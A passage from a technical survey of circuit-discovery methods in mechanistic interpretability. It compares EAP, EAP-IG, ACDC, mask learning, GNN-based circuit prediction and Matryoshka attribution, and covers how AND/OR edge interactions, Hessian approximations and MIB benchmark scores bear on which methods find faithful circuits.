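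On the clean prompt, a small change to x or y does not affect the OR gate, so the gradient for each edge is zero and EAP gives both edges a score of 0. The AND gate has a gradient of 1 for each edge, so EAP finds both. ACDC keeps both edges of the AND gate, but for the OR gate it removes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a one-layer transformer with an OR gate, where ACDC and a mask-learning method called Subnetwork Probing each found one of the two inputs and a gradient-based score found neither.

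When a mask has a penalty for each edge, dropping one redundant edge also lowers the loss. Suppose the loss is 1 minus the output, plus 0.6 for each edge kept. For the OR gate, keeping one edge gives a loss of 0.6, compared with 1 for keeping neither. For the AND gate, keeping both edges gives a loss of 1.2, so the best mask drops both, although they have the same joint effect as the OR gate's edges. A lower penalty would fix this, but the mask's starting weights can also matter. If both start below 1/2, the AND gate's gradient is zero, and only the penalty changes them.

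Researchers can also work in the other direction, starting from the corrupted prompt and inserting clean messages. This swaps the two cases, just as adding edges to an empty graph reversed the ranking from deletion in Example 1. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, summarize how many edges of each pair the methods can recover:

| Method | OR pair, clean start | AND pair, clean start | OR pair, corrupted start | AND pair, corrupted start |
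|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | neither | both | both | neither |
| ACDC | one | both | both | one |
| Mask learning | one | both | both | one |

A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient along a path from the corrupted to the clean prompt. If x and y rise together from 0 to 1, the OR gate has a gradient of 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, and the AND gate has the reverse. Every edge then gets a score of 1/2, which is also its Shapley value. Both methods therefore find all four edges but do not distinguish the two gates.

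### Separating AND from OR

Chen and colleagues classify edges by comparing the circuits found from the clean and corrupted starts. An edge that appears only in the circuit from the clean start belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only in the circuit from the corrupted start belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears in both is additive.

Taken literally, this rule misclassifies some redundant edges when the circuits come from ACDC or mask learning. These methods keep one edge of an OR pair from the clean start and both from the corrupted start, so the rule would count the edge that appears in both circuits as additive. EAP avoids this because it finds either both edges or neither. The two circuits also need to be about the same size, or the larger one will contain additive edges that the smaller one lacks.

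Chen and colleagues tested the classification on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Removing one edge of an OR gate had little effect, while removing one edge of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. This partly follows from how they sorted the edges. A more informative result is that OR gates almost always combined components that earlier research had assigned the same function, while AND gates usually combined different functions, so redundant edges in this circuit may back each other up.

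They also measured how much the circuits varied over 30 random seeds. On the same task, with 1,000 edges per circuit, two circuits from mask learning differed in about 90 more edges when the method used only the clean start than when it used both. The increase was 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP. This fits the table, since ACDC and mask learning have to choose between redundant edges and EAP does not.

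The gates also explain why the keep test and the removal test favour different circuits. To preserve the behaviour, a circuit needs both edges of each AND pair but only one edge of each OR pair. The reverse holds for a circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour. In Example 1, keeping a, b and c preserves the full output, and removing a, c and d reduces it to zero. Circuits from both starts did better on the removal test and about equally well on the keep test, so Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is mainly theoretical so far.

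### A formula for two edges that meet

Real interactions can be weaker than those of a perfect AND or OR gate. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive an approximation for two edges that enter the same component. Let u be the component's clean input and L(u) the model's performance as a function of that input. Patching the edges changes the input by d₁ and d₂, so their interaction is

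I = L(u + d₁ + d₂) − L(u + d₁) − L(u + d₂) + L(u).

This is the interaction formula from the first section with all other edges in place. If L is smooth and the changes are small, each term is approximately a constant plus a linear and a quadratic part. The constants and linear parts cancel, and so do the quadratic parts that involve only one edge. This leaves

I ≈ d₁ᵀ Q d₂,

where Q is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at the clean input. The error shrinks with the cube of the size of the changes. EAP uses only the linear part, so its scores leave out the interaction entirely.

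Suppose L multiplies two numbers that are both 1 on the clean prompt, and patching each of two edges lowers a different number by 0.1. Each patch alone lowers the output by 0.1, but both together lower it by 0.19, so the interaction is 0.01. The Hessian formula also gives (−0.1) × 1 × (−0.1) = 0.01. EAP would predict a joint drop of 0.2, which is nearly right. But if each patch lowers its number by 1, either patch alone reduces the output to zero, and the interaction is 1. EAP would then predict a joint drop of 2, twice the true value.

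The formula can fail completely for larger changes. The OR gate above has an interaction of −1, but its function is flat around the clean input, so the Hessian there is zero. Tan and colleagues note that the smoothness assumption fails at the kink of a ReLU, but the four-term definition still works. The formula also does not cover two edges on the same path, where patching the later edge can override the effect of patching the earlier one.

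### Predicting circuits with a GNN

Tan and colleagues cite these interactions as a reason to train a GNN to find circuits. In their method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), the GNN explains the transformer. The GNN receives the transformer's computation graph, with activations and gradients as features, and learns from examples with known circuits. Message passing lets its prediction for one edge depend on related edges. Once trained, the GNN can score the edges of a new transformer without learning from scratch.

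Nobody knows the correct circuits of ordinary language models, so the examples are semi-synthetic. Each starts with a short program that a compiler turns into a transformer. The researchers then train another transformer to carry out the same computation with more realistic weights. They used 25 examples for training and model selection and held out 16 for testing. The largest test graph had 1,520 edges.

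The main measure was edge AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen circuit edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. GCL had a median of 0.946 on the 16 held-out cases, and 0.926 without message passing. An adapted version of PGExplainer, the GNN explainer from the SubgraphX comparison, had a median of 0.950. It was trained separately on each transformer to find a mask that preserves the output. EAP-IG did better than both GCL and PGExplainer.

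A method with a high AUROC can still select many wrong edges, because the correct circuit typically contains only about 6% of the edges. The next table shows each method's precision and recall when its circuit can be no larger than the correct one. Precision is the share of selected edges that are correct, and recall is the share of correct edges that the method selects.

| Method | Median precision | Median recall |
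|---|---|---|
| GCL | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.381 | 0.300 |
| Adapted PGExplainer | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| ACDC | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| EAP-IG | 0.583 | 0.583 |

Message passing clearly helped GCL here, but ACDC and both versions of EAP were more accurate. The ranking depends on how one computes AUROC. When Tan and colleagues used every possible score threshold instead of ten fixed circuit sizes, ACDC had the highest median, and the gap between GCL with and without message passing grew from 0.02 to 0.09.

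None of this shows that GCL improved because it learned interactions. Message passing also gives the GNN information about where an edge lies in the graph and lets it average out noise in the features, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that there could be other reasons for the gain. A direct test would measure the interactions between many pairs of edges and check whether message passing helps most where the interactions are large.

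### Dividing an attention head's credit

Shapley values are impractical to compute for 32,000 edges but easy to compute for the three inputs of one attention head. The query and key together determine which positions the head reads from, and the value determines what it copies. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) treats these three inputs as players. It runs each head on all eight combinations of clean and corrupted inputs and measures how far the head's output points towards the right answer.

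As with edges, the shares do not show whether a head needs both a clean query and a clean key or only one of them. The eight measurements would show this, but the method uses only the shares.

To score an edge into a head, Saurez and colleagues multiply each share by the fraction of that input's signal that comes from the earlier component, add the three products, and scale the result by the head's importance. The fractions for all earlier components sum to 1. This split is linear, so the method can account for an interaction between a query and a key but not for one between two components that feed the same query.

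The circuits were often about as faithful as those from EAP but usually less faithful than those from EAP-IG. In a multiple-choice task on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap from the full model's behaviour averaged 0.13 for both their method and EAP, and 0.05 for EAP-IG. The comparison tests the whole method, so it does not show how much the Shapley shares contribute.

### Separate scores or joint optimization?

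The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares circuit methods on ordinary language models. It tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computes

faithfulness = [v(S) − v(∅)] / [v(all) − v(∅)].

The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry in a competition based on MIB, reports that EAP-IG had the best score for most models and tasks in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well. These approaches still scored components separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that RelP was the best attribution method on MIB at the time. RelP also scores components separately,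 and it needs only one backward pass, through a version of the model with linear approximations replacing its non-linear steps.

In September 2026, a method that optimizes all the edges' scores together took first place on the official leaderboard. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.6 for the method, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. At each training step, the method chooses a random circuit size k, converts the edges' scores into mask weights that add up to k, and adjusts the scores to improve the model's performance under that mask. This produces one ranking that should work at every size. Older mask-learning methods have to train a new mask for each size, which took about 50 times as much computation in the paper's tests.

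The size of the lead is hard to interpret. Circuits that reproduced the model exactly at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model. They can do this by leaving out edges that work against the right answer. CPR also gives half its weight to circuits with more than 50% of the edges, and even a random ranking scores about 0.25.

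Arora and colleagues therefore add a measure called compactness, which counts how often the circuit rates the right answer above the wrong one and gives more weight to small circuits. Their method scored either higher or slightly lower than integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG, depending on which parts of the model they ranked. Joint optimization alone was not enough for high compactness, because two older mask-learning methods trained at a single circuit size did worse than a simple gradient score.

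The results also do not show that interactions account for the improvement. When Arora and colleagues ranked whole components instead of edges, patching each component separately gave a ranking similar to their method's. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with both, mainly about MLP blocks. Patching one component at a time ignores interactions but measures each effect exactly, so the gradient methods may be weaker largely because they estimate single effects inaccurately.

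When edges interact, a single ranking also may not give the best circuit at every size. In Example 1, the best single edge is c or d, with an output of 0.3, but the best pair is a and b, with 0.6, so no ranking can give the best circuit at both sizes. Ranking the edges c, a, b, d gives outputs of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 with one, two and three edges, while a, b, c, d gives 0, 0.6 and 0.9. Both average 0.5, so training on all three sizes equally would not favour either ranking. Such conflicts may be uncommon in practice, since Arora and colleagues found that the older methods, which train a separate mask for each size, also produced nearly nested circuits.
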